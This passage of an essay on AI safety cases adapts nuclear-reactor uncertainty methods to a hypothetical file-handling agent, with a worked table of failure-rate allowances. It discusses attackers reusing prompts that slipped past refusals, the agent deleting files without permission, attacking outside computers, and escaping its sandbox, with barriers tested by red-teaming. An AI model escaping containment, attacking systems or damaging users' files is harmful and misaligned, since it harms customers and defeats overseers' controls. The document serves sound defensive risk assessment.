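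A percentile of random reactor accidents is meaningful because no one times a pipe break for when the plant is most vulnerable. Someone attacking an AI system, however, can look for the 8.5 percent of disallowed requests that Astra did not refuse, then reuse the wording that worked. The average refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would resist a determined attacker. The developer needs to bound what such a person could do after getting past the refusals, for example by limiting who has access and stopping suspicious accounts.

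### A combined argument for one deployment

The CSAU group sampled the uncertainties it could calculate and added bounds for effects that TRAC modeled badly. An AI developer could similarly sample the uncertainties it can measure, bound those it cannot, and add separate biases for known defects. The following adaptation and its numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose a developer wants to release an agent that will do a million office tasks a year on customers' files. A regulator requires 95 percent confidence that the agent will delete or overwrite files without permission in at most 1,000 tasks per million. The developer freezes the agent and its safeguards, then runs it on simulated tasks drawn at random from real use.

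The developer knows of two defects in the test. The automated grader misses one failure in five, so the developer divides the measured rate by 0.8. In earlier releases, real failure rates were up to twice the simulated ones, so the developer doubles the result. It also expects 200 tasks per million to run longer than any simulated task. Since it has no data on these, it assumes the agent will damage files in all of them.

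| Failures per million tasks | 20,000 tests, 4 failures | 100,000 tests, 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 200 | 200 |
| Allowance for sampling, 95% upper limit | +258 | +91 |
| Failures the grader misses | +114 | +73 |
| Difference between simulation and real use | +572 | +363 |
| Very long tasks, all assumed to fail | +200 | +200 |
| Total | 1,344 | 927 |

With 20,000 tests, the upper limit from sampling alone is 458, which would pass easily. The total fails because of the biases and the bound. If the developer had planned 100,000 tests from the start and seen the same failure rate, the total would pass with 73 to spare. The 95 percent confidence applies only to the sampling allowance, so the conclusion also depends on the other allowances being large enough.

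The doubling matters most. A factor of two is at the low end of the errors that Williams and colleagues reported. With a factor of five, at the high end, the total for 100,000 tests would be about 2,000, and more tests could not bring it below 1,000. The developer would have to make the simulation more realistic or reduce the agent's failure rate. It could also refuse very long tasks, which would remove 200 from the total. Keeping the allowances separate shows which of these changes would help.

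The agent might also attack computers outside the customer's network. Seeing no such attack in 100,000 tests would support only the claim that the rate is below about 30 per million, or 30 attacks a year, which is far too many. So the developer instead bounds this risk by assuming that the agent is able and willing to attack, and giving it no internet access and no credentials for outside systems.

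Since barriers can fail, the developer uses the single-failure assumption from reactor licensing. The developer assumes that the agent has escaped its sandbox and checks whether a separate network barrier would still contain it. The two barriers must not share software or passwords, because one flaw could defeat both. Testers also attack the barriers with the strongest models available, as OpenAI does with its own containment. These tests cannot prove that the barriers will hold, but a successful escape would reveal that the bound is false before any customer depends on it.

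On this evidence, the developer could release the agent for work on customers' files but not with internet access. If customers later ask for internet access, the developer can't use the spare 73 failures per million to justify it. That margin concerns damaged files, and the tests behind it provide almost no information about attacks on other people's computers.
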